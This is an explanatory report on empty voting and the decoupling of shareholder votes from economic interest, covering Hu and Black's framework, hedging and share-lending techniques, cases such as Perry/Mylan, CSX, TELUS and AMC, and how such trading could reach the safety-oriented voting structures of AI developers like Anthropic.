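# Empty voting and decoupled interests as a risk for the governance of AI developers

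## What is empty voting, and how do votes come apart from economic interest?

Empty voting means casting more votes in a company than one's economic interest in it would carry. Usually, an investor owns voting shares but has also signed a contract that pays out when the share price falls. The investor keeps all the votes but bears less of the risk, or none. If the contract gains more than the shares lose, the investor profits when the company does badly. Hu and Black (2006), two scholars at the University of Texas, named the practice in *The New Vote Buying* after noticing that hedge funds (lightly regulated investment pools for institutions and the wealthy) were using such contracts around company votes. In *Equity and Debt Decoupling and Empty Voting II*, Hu and Black (2008) counted more than 80 cases, in over 20 countries, in which votes had been separated from economic interest.

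Empty voting matters for artificial intelligence because some AI developers use voting rights as a safety measure. Anthropic has share classes that give a trust and the founders far more votes than their stakes would otherwise carry. At OpenAI, a nonprofit foundation appoints the directors of the business. These powers, called "safety control rights", are meant to let someone other than ordinary investors protect a safety mission. Whether a hedged investor could weaken them depends on what voting rights and economic interest a share carries and how the two can be separated.

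### Shares, boards and charters

A share is a bundle of rights in a company. It entitles its holder to dividends and to part of whatever remains if the company winds up, and the holder gains or loses money when the share's price moves. The holder can also vote, inspect the company's books and sue its directors for breach of duty. A holder's economic interest is what they gain or lose when the shares change in value, after counting any hedges (positions that offset the gain or loss).

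Delaware law governs Anthropic, OpenAI's business, and many other large American companies. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, a company's business operates "by or under the direction of a board of directors" unless the statute or the company's charter provides otherwise. Shareholders elect the directors, normally at an annual meeting, and the state's guide, Delaware Corporate Law's *The Delaware Way*, adds that some major transactions need the shareholders' consent as well as the board's. Shareholders therefore exert most of their influence by choosing directors.

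A company's charter, or certificate of incorporation, is the founding document it files with the state. It sets out the company's classes of shares and what each class may vote on.

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose charter also names a public benefit. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires its directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company materially affects, and the named benefit. An informed and disinterested decision about the balance satisfies their duty unless no person of sound judgment would have approved it. Only shareholders can sue over the balance, and they must together hold at least 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. The corporate form does not determine who elects the directors, so the public purpose is only about as secure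 as the votes that elect them.

### Why the law ties votes to economic interest

Under the Delaware Code's *Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice* subchapter, each share carries one vote unless the charter provides otherwise, so a shareholder's votes are proportional to their stake.

The main argument for this rule is that shareholders have an incentive to vote well. They receive what remains after the company has paid everybody else, so they gain from good decisions and lose from bad ones, and the more shares they hold, the stronger the incentive. Hu and Black add that tying votes to shares makes takeovers possible, since a buyer who thinks the managers are doing badly can buy the shares, get the votes with them, and replace the board. It also gives managers a claim to legitimacy, because they can point to the owners' vote as their authority to control other people's property.

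Votes that trade separately from economic risk may also sell for far too little. One small shareholder's vote almost never decides anything, so its owner will sell it for very little, but a majority of votes decides who controls the company. Hu and Black (2007), in *Hedge Funds, Insiders, and the Decoupling of Economic and Voting Ownership*, measure this difference in power with the Shapley value, a game-theory measure of how likely a voter is to tip the result. Suppose that one large holder has a fraction x of the votes and a great many tiny holders have the rest. For x below one half, the large holder's share of the power is x/(1 − x). A 20 percent block has 25 percent of the power, a 40 percent block about 67 percent, and a 50 percent block all of it. When the block reaches 40 percent, a small holder has only about 56 percent of the power that their share of the votes would suggest, and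 at 50 percent they have none. Small holders who see a block growing therefore have a reason to sell their votes early and at a low price, even if they would all be better off refusing.

Separating votes from economic interest may also have benefits. Founders who can sell stock without losing control may accept outside money for growth that they would otherwise turn down, and may invest in projects whose payoff outsiders cannot yet judge. Some trading of votes might also improve decisions. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), in a release in the Federal Register (2010), cited the argument that well-informed investors could gather votes from people who know less and then vote in everybody's interest. This argument holds only if the informed investor has a positive stake in the company, so it fails for an investor who has hedged that stake away.

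The theory also assumes that the goal is a higher share value. Hu and Black state this assumption and set aside the interests of people other than shareholders. The assumption holds only partly in a public benefit corporation, where a decision that protects the public may cost shareholders money. A stake in the share price still disciplines voters there, but it is a less complete guide to how they should vote.

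### Hu and Black's framework

"Decoupling" is the general word for any arrangement that separates the votes attached to shares from the economic interest in them. To tell how far it has gone in a particular case, one has to add up everything that the voter owns. Hu and Black sort the items into shares of the company where the vote takes place; "coupled assets", meaning derivatives, share loans and other contracts whose return follows those shares directly; and "related non-host assets", such as shares in another company that the vote would affect. The plainer name for the last group is related interests. The sum looks like this:

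Net economic interest = shares held + share-equivalents of all derivatives and loans + share-equivalents of related interests

Each term after the first can be positive or negative. A contract that gains a dollar when the share loses a dollar counts as minus one share. An option usually counts as a fraction of a share, called its delta, because its value moves by less than the share price. The delta changes as the price moves. Related interests are harder to convert because their value depends on the decision being voted on, not directly on the share price. They have to be converted separately for each vote, by comparing what the voter would gain outside the company with what one share would lose in value.

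An empty voter is somebody whose votes substantially exceed this sum. Hu and Black don't define "substantially" precisely, and the SEC's 2010 definition in the Federal Register also uses the word.

Related interests, such as shares in another company that the vote affects, are a major reason investors use empty voting. A fund that owns shares in a takeover target benefits if the bidder overpays. It can buy the bidder's shares, hedge them, and vote for the deal, as the hedge fund Perry Corp. prepared to do in 2004 with shares of the drug maker Mylan. Shares in a competitor or a supplier can create a similar motive.

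The framework also covers the opposite pattern, in which an investor has the risk without the votes. Hu and Black call this "hidden (morphable) ownership". It was hidden because, when they wrote, disclosure rules in most countries were based on votes, and morphable because the investor could often turn the position into votes at short notice. Perry did so in New Zealand. In May 2001 it sold 31 million shares of a company named Rubicon to two derivatives dealers and entered contracts with them that paid it the return on the same number of shares. The next month it reported that it was no longer a 5 percent holder. In July 2002, just before a shareholder meeting, it ended the contracts, bought the shares back from the dealers and disclosed a stake of 16 percent. As Hu and Black recount, another shareholder challenged Perry's right to vote, and the New Zealand courts upheld the non-disclosure.

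Perry had no written right to get those shares back. It relied on the dealers having bought shares to cover their own risk and having no better use for them. Hidden ownership is therefore best thought of as a good chance of getting votes, not a claim to them. In 2006 Pershing Square, another hedge fund, held contracts on shares of Sears Canada and wanted the underlying shares so that it could vote against a buyout. It did not get them, because the bank holding them had since started working for the bidder.

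### How the techniques work

The simplest way to hold an empty vote, without derivatives, is to sell shares after the record date. A company has to know in advance who may vote at a meeting, so its board picks a record date, and whoever holds the shares on that day can vote them. In Delaware the date must fall between 10 and 60 days before the meeting. For a meeting on 30 June, the board could choose 1 May. An investor who buys in April and sells in the first week of May can still vote at the end of June, according to the corporate-law teaching text on Open Casebook. The seller votes without bearing any risk from the shares, while the buyer bears that risk but cannot vote until the next meeting. Most of this happens unintentionally, through ordinary trading. Since 2009 a Delaware board has been able to set a later record date for voting than for notice, up to the day of the meeting, although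 in 2010 the SEC thought that its own rules on mailing documents to voters were an obstacle to using a very late date.

Borrowing shares over the record date gives the same result without even a few weeks of risk. Pension funds and other large investors lend out shares for a fee. Under a standard loan, the borrower gets full formal title, including the vote, but the lender keeps the risk and receives any dividends from the borrower. Either side can end the loan at any time, so a borrower who wants only the vote can take the loan just before the record date and return the shares just after, which is called record date capture.

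Borrowing shares for their votes was cheap when Hu and Black studied it. A typical loan cost about 0.2 percent of the shares' value per year, or less than $10,000 for one day's votes on $1 billion of stock. Sixteen lending banks alone had $3.6 trillion of American shares on offer in the second quarter of 2007, and an industry source guessed conservatively that a borrower could readily get 20 percent or more of a typical large company's shares. These figures are for big, widely held companies in quiet times. The fee can be much higher where insiders hold most of the stock or many people already want to borrow it. In the United States, the Federal Reserve's Regulation T also stops many brokers from lending shares for voting.

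Share lending developed to serve short sellers, who borrow shares, sell them, and hope to buy replacements later for less. Whoever buys the borrowed shares gets both the vote and the risk, and doesn't know about the loan. The lender still bears the risk but has no vote. The short seller has no vote either, and gains when the price drops. None of the three is an empty voter unless the short seller also owns other shares in the same company. The short seller can then vote those shares while the short position cancels their risk.

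A total return swap is a private contract that can also separate votes from economic interest. One party promises to pay the other any rise in a share's price, plus dividends, and receives payment for any fall. No shares have to change hands. A fund that owns shares and makes this promise to a dealer keeps the votes, while the dealer takes on the economic risk. The dealer normally offsets that risk by borrowing shares and selling them short.

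Together, these steps can move votes in bulk without disturbing the market. Suppose the fund buys its shares from the dealer and enters the swap at the same time, and the dealer borrows the shares it delivers. The fund's swap offsets its shares, the dealer's swap offsets its short position, and the votes have passed from the original lender to the fund. Nobody has traded on an exchange, so the share price is unlikely to move. Hu and Black regard this combination as a full substitute for borrowing the shares directly, and they say Regulation T does not prevent it.

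Shareholders can also use options to shed part of their economic interest while keeping their votes. A put option is a right to sell at a set price, so buying one limits a shareholder's losses. A call option is a right to buy at a set price, so a shareholder who sells one gives up the gains above that price. Doing both makes a collar. Hu and Black give the example of an executive whose shares trade at $50 and who sets the floor at $45 and the ceiling at $60. For the life of the options, the executive can lose at most $5 a share and gain at most $10, and keeps every vote. The dealer on the other side bears the losses below $45 and receives the gains above $60. The collar costs nothing up front if the money from selling the call pays for the put. If the two options together lose 60 cents when the share gains a dollar, a million collared shares count as 400,000 in the sum above, and the holder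 is a partly empty voter.

Shareholders can also hedge with contracts that don't refer to the shares. The SEC release in the Federal Register describes shareholders buying credit default swaps, which pay if a company fails to repay its debts and tend to gain value as its prospects worsen. Lenders can use the same contracts to become "empty creditors", who keep their rights against a borrower after hedging away the loss they would suffer if it failed.

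### A worked example

Suppose a fund holds 10 million shares of a company at $100 each, worth $1 billion in total. An upcoming vote could lower the share price by $10 if it goes the wrong way. The table compares cases with the same 10 million votes but different amounts of financial risk for the voter, ignoring fees.

| Position | Votes | Net economic interest, in shares | Result if the price falls by $10 |
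|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million shares, no hedge | 10 million | 10 million | Loses $100 million |
| 10 million shares, 9.9 million hedged by swap | 10 million | 100,000 | Loses $1 million |
| 10 million shares borrowed over the record date | 10 million | 0 | No gain or loss |
| 10 million shares, 12 million sold short through swaps | 10 million | −2 million | Gains $20 million |

With 9.9 million shares hedged, the fund keeps all of its votes but only one percent of its former risk. It still has a slight preference for the price to hold up, but any private benefit of more than $1 million from the bad outcome would outweigh that preference. Without the hedge, the benefit would have to exceed $100 million.

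With 12 million shares sold short, the fund loses $100 million on its shares if the price falls by $10, but collects $120 million on its swaps. It now has a reason to vote for whatever does the most damage. Hu and Black treat this as a different kind of problem from a zero interest, which seems right, because a voter with a negative stake has an incentive to vote badly, while one with nothing at stake merely lacks an incentive to vote well. The fund makes the $20 million only if the price falls, and its 10 million votes may not be enough to make that happen. If the price rises by $10, the fund loses $20 million.

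A related interest can have the same effect even if the fund is not net short. Suppose the fund has fully hedged its 10 million shares, so it neither gains nor loses on them, and also owns 5 million shares of another company that would rise by $6 each if the damaging vote passed. The fund would make $30 million from a decision that costs the first company's shareholders $10 a share. Its outside holding is therefore equivalent to minus 3 million shares of the first company, and since the hedged shares add nothing, that is also its net economic interest in the vote. Counting only the fund's positions in the first company would give a net interest of zero and miss its incentive to support the damaging vote.

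### Decoupling by trade and decoupling by charter

All of these techniques start with ordinary shares that carry equal votes and then separate the votes from the economic interest. A company can also separate the two in its charter. The Delaware Code's *Stock and Dividends* subchapter lets a company issue classes of stock with full, limited or no voting powers, if the charter or a board resolution authorised by the charter sets out those powers. The most familiar result is the dual-class company, in which founders hold shares with perhaps ten votes each and the public holds shares with one vote or none.

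Delaware law even lets a company's charter make a share's votes depend on who owns it. The charter of Bumble, a dating-app company, gives each share one vote, or ten if it belongs to a "Principal Stockholder", which in practice meant the founder and the investment firm Blackstone. A shareholder argued that the statute did not allow this, but Vice Chancellor Laster of the Delaware Court of Chancery upheld the arrangement.

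A founder with ten votes a share is an empty voter on the bare definition. Hu and Black accept that dual-class structures fall within their term and then set them aside, and the SEC excluded them from its definition because the charter discloses them fully. The reasons for treating them separately are mostly about timing and knowledge. A charter normally sets out the unequal votes before outsiders buy, so outsiders can pay less for the weaker shares, and the insiders who wanted control bear its cost through the lower sale price. Decoupling by trade happens after people have bought, often in secret, so existing shareholders bear a cost they had no chance to price in. Anybody with access to a dealer can do it. A founder's high-vote shares also normally lose value when everybody else's do, while a hedged position can have a value of zero or less.

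The distinction is less clear when a company changes its charter after investors have bought shares. In the 1980s some American companies asked their shareholders to swap ordinary shares for low-vote ones with a slightly higher dividend. Shareholders agreed because each vote was worth less to its owner than the extra dividend. Hu and Black report that share prices fell on average when companies announced such plans. The regulator and the stock exchanges later banned most of them.

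A safety control right at an AI developer is decoupling, or something close to it, written into the company's charter. Its designers wanted holders whose judgment does not follow the share price to have the decisive votes, so they put those votes in special classes of stock, or in a nonprofit's power to appoint directors, where ordinary investors cannot simply buy them. The techniques above work only on shares that somebody will sell or lend. But the company's ordinary shares usually keep some votes too, and the holders of the special shares may have stakes of their own that they could hedge. Trading might therefore still undo what the charter set up.

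## What has happened when investors voted shares they had hedged or borrowed?

Perry Corp's purchase of Mylan votes in 2004 is the best-documented case of empty voting, although the planned shareholder vote never took place. Most of the detail comes from the SEC's 2009 order, *In the Matter of Perry Corp*, which ended its case against the fund.

### Perry and Mylan

In July 2004 Mylan, a maker of generic drugs, agreed to buy King Pharmaceuticals by giving King's shareholders 0.9 Mylan shares for each King share. The offer was worth 61 percent more than King's market price, and both companies' shareholders had to approve it. Perry already owned 4.3 million King shares, on which it had a paper loss of $20.4 million. King's share price rose almost 25 percent on the news, so Perry could have sold and recovered part of that loss.

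Perry chose a merger arbitrage trade instead, keeping its King shares and selling Mylan shares short. If the merger closed, each King share would turn into 0.9 of a Mylan share, which Perry could use to repay the Mylan shares it had borrowed. Its profit on each King share would be the difference between the price of 0.9 Mylan shares and the price of one King share on the day it set up the trade. That difference existed because the merger might fail. If the merger closed, Perry would earn this profit whatever happened to Mylan's price in the meantime.

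In September an activist investor announced a 6.8 percent stake in Mylan and promised to fight the merger. Within ten days the stake had reached 8.9 percent, and the arbitrage gap had widened from $3.26 to $5.19 a share as traders judged approval less likely.

Perry responded by acquiring 26.6 million Mylan shares, or 9.89 percent of the company, to vote in favour. Two banks supplied 21 million of them by borrowing the shares, selling them short to Perry, and signing swaps that cancelled the price risk on both sides. Perry bought the other 5.6 million on the open market, and already had short positions of at least that size from its arbitrage trade. An investor would normally use the new shares to close the short positions and stop paying fees on them. Perry kept both so that it could vote the shares, and the SEC treated the needless fees as further evidence that Perry wanted the shares only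 for their votes.

Perry paid only $5.76 million, net of the interest it earned, for the votes on $492 million of stock, or about 22 cents a vote. On 11 November, when its King holding was largest, a completed merger would have turned the $20.4 million loss into a $21.3 million profit. The votes therefore cost about a seventh of the $41.7 million difference the merger would have made to Perry.

Perry also had a lot to gain from secrecy. If other traders had known that a holder of almost 10 percent of Mylan's votes supported the merger, the arbitrage gap would have narrowed and further arbitrage trades would have earned less. Perry told the banks to sell to it after hours or in foreign markets, where the sales would not appear in public trade reports. On many days it bought more Mylan shares this way than all the exchanges together reported. Meanwhile it kept adding to its King position, and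 $21.8 million of the $41.7 million came from arbitrage trades it made after the activist had gone public.

American law requires investors to disclose a stake above 5 percent, and Perry's disclosure was due by 3 October. Perry filed it on 29 November, a week after a news article speculated that Perry and other hedge funds had bought Mylan votes without taking on any economic interest. A routine filing earlier in November had listed 16.9 million Mylan shares among Perry's holdings in 216 companies, but that form requires much less detail.

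King then announced that it would have to restate its earnings, and the two companies dropped the merger in February 2005 for reasons unrelated to Perry. Perry's block was slightly larger than the activist's last reported stake, so it might well have mattered in a close vote, but there is no way to tell. In 2009 Perry paid a $150,000 penalty for late disclosure, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. The SEC did not accuse Perry of breaking any rule by planning to vote hedged shares.

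### Other merger votes

Hu and Black describe several other mergers in which voters had a reason to disregard the interests of the company whose shares they were voting. When the French insurer AXA agreed to buy the American insurer MONY in 2004, it raised money with bonds that would convert into cheap AXA shares only if the purchase went through. Investors who owned the bonds apparently bought MONY shares to vote for the merger, and investors who had bet against the bonds apparently did the same to vote against it. There were also rumours of empty voting in the very close vote on Hewlett-Packard's purchase of Compaq in 2002, but nobody seems to have confirmed them.

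A dispute at Multi-Fineline Electronix (M-Flex), a Delaware company, is more instructive for AI developers because it involved a safeguard in a charter. In 2006 M-Flex offered to buy MFS Technologies, a Singapore company. WBL held a majority of both companies, so M-Flex might overpay for WBL's benefit. To guard against this, M-Flex's charter required approval from a majority of the minority shareholders, those other than WBL. A special committee of M-Flex's board advised them to vote no.

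M-Flex then alleged in court that the hedge fund Stark held at least 48 percent of the minority shares. According to the complaint, Stark had hedged most or all of its interest in M-Flex and also owned a large stake in MFS, so it would profit if M-Flex overpaid. Hu and Black did not try to check these allegations. If the allegations are true, the safeguard made the takeover vote easier to capture, because Stark needed to dominate only the minority shares, a much smaller block than the whole company.

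### Borrowed votes at Henderson Investment and British Land

The clearest case of an outside investor's empty votes changing an outcome comes from Hong Kong, though the evidence for it is weaker. In 2006 Henderson Land offered to buy out the minority shareholders of its subsidiary Henderson Investment, who held 25 percent of the shares, at a price above the market. Investors expected the buyout to pass, so the subsidiary's shares rose. Under Hong Kong law, votes from 10 percent of the free-floating shares, or about 2.5 percent of all shares, could block it. Unexpectedly, 2.7 percent voted no, and the price fell by 17 percent.

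Hu and Black report that a hedge fund had apparently borrowed shares before the record date, voted them against the buyout, and then sold them short. A fund that did this would have known before anyone else that the buyout would fail. Its profit would have been up to 17 percent of the value of the shares it sold short, less fees. One fund apparently held enough votes to defeat the buyout by itself. These details are uncertain because Hu and Black gathered their cases from news stories and regulatory filings, and they warn that some of the stories relied on market rumours.

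The low threshold made the plan practical. Borrowing 2.5 percent of a company is far easier than borrowing half of it, and the borrower could guarantee the result with that block. Any rule that lets a small minority veto a decision has the same weakness if that minority can lend or sell its votes.

Investors who borrow votes don't always have a motive to harm the company. In 2002 the hedge fund Laxey Partners owned about 1 percent of British Land, a large British property company, and borrowed another 8 percent just before the record date. It used its votes, over 9 percent of the total, to support a proposal to break up the company. Laxey had about nine votes for each share whose risk it bore, which makes it an empty voter on any definition. But its economic stake was still positive, so it stood to gain if the break-up raised the share price and lose if the price fell. Hu and Black cite the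 case as an example of how borrowing shares might help outside investors challenge managers when most shareholders are too scattered to organise. British Land's head of investor relations later said that Laxey had not proposed any viable change that shareholders would have wanted, according to a 2007 article on Hu and Black's work.

### TCI and the banks' votes at CSX

In the fight over the American railroad CSX, the hedge fund TCI had a large economic interest, while the banks it dealt with had the empty votes. TCI believed that CSX was badly run and that better management would raise the share price. It started buying total return swaps on CSX shares in October 2006. By the end of March 2007 the swaps gave it the gains and losses on about 14 percent of the company, although it owned no shares. After a trial in May 2008, Judge Lewis Kaplan of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District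 of New York explained how this worked in *CSX Corporation v. The Children's Investment Fund Management (UK) LLP*.

The banks on the other side of TCI's swaps would lose money if CSX's price rose, so they hedged by buying CSX shares. They nearly always bought one share for each share in the swap, on the same day or the next. They could vote those shares but had no economic interest in them. TCI divided its swaps among eight banks so that none of them would own more than 5 percent of CSX and have to disclose the swaps.

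Kaplan saw three ways the swaps could affect the company's votes. A bank might decline to vote its shares, which would give every other vote more weight. It might let the fund influence how it voted. Or it might decide for itself, knowing that the fund could take its swap business elsewhere. The banks' policies varied. Citigroup did not normally vote such shares, though it admitted that it might, and Deutsche Bank did not prohibit its swap clients from trying to influence its votes.

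TCI understood the value of these votes. In the spring of 2007, as a fight over board seats became more likely, it converted part of its position into shares that it could vote itself, reaching about 4 percent of the company. That autumn it moved swaps covering about 9 percent of CSX to Deutsche Bank and Citigroup. Christopher Hohn, who ran TCI, gave the banks' safety as one reason, but also acknowledged discussing whether the two would be helpful "in terms of a potential vote of any hedge shares". TCI left swaps covering only 1,000 shares each with the other six banks to obscure where it had concentrated its swaps.

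Large numbers of CSX shares also moved into Deutsche Bank just before the record date and out again just after. CSX argued that the bank had been lending the shares out and had called them back to vote them in TCI's favour. TCI replied that the bank probably wanted to collect a dividend due at about the same time. CSX then postponed its meeting and set a new record date with no dividend nearby, and shares moved in a similar way again. Kaplan thought this made the dividend explanation unlikely. The question of whether TCI and the bank had an agreement about the votes was still "a close one", and Kaplan decided the case without settling it.

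CSX's managers had known about the swaps almost from the start, because TCI told them about the swaps to put pressure on them. The public learned from CSX's quarterly report in April 2007 that TCI had a significant position. In December, TCI and an allied fund, 3G, disclosed that they were working together and held 8.3 percent of the shares as well as the swaps. They put up candidates for five of the twelve board seats. Kaplan found that the funds had disclosed too late but let them vote their shares at the meeting on 25 June 2008, and the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld his decision to let them vote in *CSX Corp. v. The Children's Inv. Fund Mgmt* (2011). Kaplan ruled two weeks before the meeting, so his opinion could not address whether the banks' shares affected the result.

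TCI wanted a higher share price, so its interests roughly matched those of CSX's other shareholders. The banks' position is more worrying, because they held a large share of the votes in a major railroad as a by-product of someone else's trade, and their main reason to care how they voted was to keep a client happy.

### Mason and TELUS

Mason Capital, a New York hedge fund, used a hedged position to oppose a change in voting rights at TELUS, a Canadian telecommunications company. TELUS had voting and non-voting shares that were otherwise almost identical, and the voting shares usually cost 4 or 5 percent more. In February 2012 TELUS proposed to exchange every non-voting share for a voting one, which would eliminate the price difference, and the gap narrowed. The plan needed a two-thirds majority in each class.

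According to Davies' *Guide to Shareholder Activism and Proxy Contests in Canada*, Mason bought almost 19 percent of the voting shares and sold short a similar number of voting and non-voting shares. Mondaq's *British Columbia Court of Appeal Permits Hedge Fund to Requisition a Shareholder* explains that Mason intended to vote against the plan and profit when the price gap widened again. Suppose, in round numbers, that Mason bought a voting share at $50.50 and shorted a non-voting share at $50. If the plan failed and the gap returned to $2.50, Mason would make $2 on the pair, even if both prices had fallen. Mason therefore cared only about how the exchange would affect the gap, while TELUS's other shareholders wanted to know whether it was good for the company.

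The size of Mason's net economic interest in the company was disputed. The usual figure is 0.21 percent, but TELUS (2012) later put it at 0.02 percent, and Bernard Black, one of the two scholars who named empty voting, estimated it at 5.5 percent. ABlawg (2012), a Canadian law blog, notes that Black had financial ties to Mason and that the courts seemed to accept the lower figure. It says the interest was hard to measure partly because Mason had borrowed shares of both classes. Even by Black's estimate, Mason had about 33 million votes but an economic interest equal to only 18 million shares.

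Mason probably couldn't have blocked the first plan alone. Opponents needed more than a third of the votes cast by the voting class, so Mason's 19 percent block would have been enough only if fewer than about 57 percent of the shares had voted. Even if every share had voted, though, the block would have supplied more than half of the votes needed. TELUS withdrew the plan in May 2012, after Mason campaigned against it, according to Lexpert, a Canadian legal publication.

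TELUS then proposed a similar plan that needed only a simple majority of the voting shares, along with two-thirds of the non-voting shares. Mason used its block to demand a shareholder meeting where it would propose a stricter voting threshold, and an appeal court let it do so despite the hedge. Mason lost when a court approved the exchange in December, and the exchange took effect in February 2013. Mason had opposed the plan publicly, and TELUS had made the hedge central to its reply, so the other shareholders knew about the hedge before they voted. The lower threshold probably mattered too, because the same 19 percent was now much further from the share needed to block the plan.

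### Mirrored votes at AMC

Outside investors have arranged most of the known empty votes, but a company's own managers can arrange them too. Hu and Black describe a Hungarian company that fought off a takeover by buying back 40 percent of its shares and lending them to friendly banks. A company cannot vote its own shares, but the banks could vote the ones they borrowed, and they bore none of the economic risk.

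In 2023 the board of AMC, an American cinema chain, used a different method called proportional voting, in which somebody casts a block of votes in the same ratio as other holders' votes. AMC needed to sell new shares after the pandemic, but its charter capped the number, and raising the cap required a shareholder vote. In 2021 the board withdrew two proposals to raise the cap because support was too weak. About 85 percent of the shareholders were individual investors, many of whom never voted.

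In August 2022 AMC issued a new security, the AMC Preferred Equity Unit. Each unit carried one vote and would convert into one common share if shareholders raised the cap on common shares. A transfer agent held the underlying stock and voted it on the unit holders' instructions. If a holder sent no instructions, the agent had to vote that holder's units in proportion to the instructions it received from other holders. For example, if holders of 60 out of 100 units sent instructions, 54 for a proposal and 6 against, the agent would split the other 40 in the same ratio, making the total 90 to 10. Common shares whose owners sent no instructions went unvoted. AMC told shareholders that a unit and a share had equal voting power and did not prominently disclose this difference, as Vice Chancellor Zurn recounted in the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re AMC Entertainment Holdings, Inc. Stockholder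 Litigation* (2023).

The board also sold a large block of units to the investment firm Antara Capital, which promised to vote for the change. On the record date, Antara held 27.8 percent of the units, equal to 17.8 percent of all the votes. Its contract barred it from selling them for at least 90 days. The day after the record date, AMC waived part of that restriction without explaining why and let Antara sell up to 26 million units before the meeting. Antara could still vote any units it sold.

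The vote took place on 14 March 2023. Most holders of common shares did not vote. The votes that holders chose to cast in favour of raising the cap represented 45.8 percent of all shares and units, short of the required majority. The agent then added 315 million mirrored votes in favour, which raised the total to about 68 percent.

Because of mirroring, each unit whose holder sent instructions counted for about 1.6 votes, so Antara's 17.8 percent of the vote worked more like 28 percent. Zurn, describing the events to review a settlement rather than to make formal findings, wrote that the proposals passed only because of the mirroring and Antara's promised votes together. Based on the figures in the opinion, mirroring appears to have mattered more. About 84 percent of the instructions from other holders were in favour, and mirroring at that ratio would still have carried the proposal without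 Antara. Those holders might have behaved differently, though, if they had thought the outcome was open.

Shareholders sued before the meeting, and the resulting settlement gave extra shares to the common holders. Zurn rejected the first version in July 2023 and approved a revised one in August (Morris James, *Chancery Approves Revised Class Action Settlement After Denying Initial Proposal Due to*). The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the approval in *In re AMC Entertainment Holdings, Inc. Stockholder Litigation* (2024). AMC is more a practical precedent for proportional voting than a legal one, because the settlement left open whether the board was entitled to use mirrored votes in this way.

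The AMC case also complicates the use of proportional voting as a safeguard. Hu and Black discuss it among their responses to empty voting, for shares whose real owners have sent no instructions. Proportional voting copies the preferences of the shareholders who do vote, so it can favor one side even though the person casting the votes makes no choice. At AMC, the board had arranged for a large and committed supporter to be among those shareholders.

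### How common is it?

Nobody knew how common empty voting was when these cases first drew attention. Hu and Black were campaigning for better disclosure partly to find out. In 2007 Hu compared the known cases to confirmed deaths from bird flu, because there might be others but any number would be speculation. Their list of decoupling examples grew from 21 in 2006 to more than 80 in 2008. This is weak evidence that the practice was growing as fast, because they had also started to count decoupling by companies, and people in the industry were sending them examples. Many entries also concern hidden ownership rather than empty voting.

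The evidence from Britain is somewhat better because the country tightened its disclosure rules for takeover bids in 2005. Hu and Black concluded from the resulting filings that decoupling around bids was reasonably common there. This suggests that the American cases were not isolated, though it is weak evidence about votes on other subjects.

Cases usually become known because something goes wrong for the voter or because the other side has a reason to investigate. Perry attracted a reporter's attention, the Henderson vote had a startling result, and CSX and TELUS had lawyers and a lot to lose. An investor who quietly voted a hedged block in an ordinary board election would attract no such attention. The known cases therefore probably leave out many others, and they cannot show how often empty votes change results. Henderson is the only case here in which an outside investor's empty votes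 probably changed the result. At AMC, the mirrored votes that the board had arranged also changed the result.

Mergers and share exchanges dominate these cases partly because people watch them closely and partly because they put a price on the outcome. Perry could calculate the value of a yes vote from the gap between two share prices, and Mason could do the same for a no vote. Both could expect to collect within months. A vote on who sits on a board, or on whether to weaken a company's safety commitments, rarely comes with such a convenient bet, so an investor would need another way to profit from it.

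None of the companies in these cases had given anyone special votes to protect a safety mission. The nearest parallels are M-Flex's minority vote and Henderson's small blocking minority. Both were meant to protect outside shareholders from a controlling owner, and both relied on shares that a hedge fund could buy or borrow.

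## Who holds the votes at Anthropic, and which of them could a hedged investor reach?

Anthropic keeps its safety control rights in special shares that nobody can buy on a stock exchange. The shares that people can buy carry just under half of the vote on ordinary shareholder matters. The seven co-founders control the rest, and a trust elects most of the board. An investor can buy, borrow and hedge those publicly available shares in the usual ways, but their votes normally cannot change a result. They could if the founders cannot agree, if most of the founders leave, or if the law gives one class of shares a separate vote.

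### The five share classes

Anthropic listed on Nasdaq in November 2026 and sold 1.127 billion Class A shares to the public at $83 each. The sale closed on 20 November (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the disclosure document for the sale, describes five classes of common stock. In the table, "general vote" means the vote on matters put to shareholders generally, including the election of directors the trust does not choose.

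| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the founders and others | One per share, and 49.9% of the general vote in total | Full |
| F | The Founder LLC, a company of the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | None |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | None |
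| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | Same as Class A |

Anthropic's charter gives Classes F, T and E votes but no economic rights. An outside investor has no way to use these shares. Class F and Class T shares never pay anything, so there is no gain or loss to hedge, and neither the founders nor the trust has any reason to lend its single share. Class E shares go only to employees. An employee who joins a competitor loses them, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026), an article on the contracts that Anthropic filed with the S-1.

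Class N has the opposite combination, a full economic interest with no general vote. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, puts Amazon's stake at 14.6 percent of the company's stock after the offering and Google's at 13.4 percent. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that Anthropic also put 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5 percent of the company, into its own Public Benefit Fund. Together the three holdings are about a third of the stock. The fund's stake implies that the company has roughly 17 billion shares in all, so at most about 11 billion are Class A.

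The founders also hold large numbers of Class A shares. Lichtenberg puts their holdings at about 240 million shares each, or 1.7 billion together, which is at least 15 percent of the class on these rough figures. Rijo found that two charities had also given Dario Amodei, the chief executive, irrevocable proxies, which let him vote their shares permanently. He neither gains nor loses money on those shares, so this is a small case of decoupling by contract. Anthropic disclosed the arrangement before the public bought shares.

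### Electing the other three directors

Class A and Class F vote together for the three directors whom the trust does not choose, and on nearly everything else that goes to shareholders. Class F carries 50.1% of these votes, so the founders would win even if every Class A share were voted against them. Issuing more Class A shares would not change this, because Class F's percentage is fixed. Anthropic warned buyers, in a passage that Lichtenberg quotes, that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter".

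Outside investors had slightly more say before the offering. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a LessWrong post on the earlier charter, holders of voting preferred stock elected one director by themselves, and common shareholders elected two more, Dario Amodei and company president Daniela Amodei. All three seats now depend on the general vote, so the founders can fill the investors' old seat too.

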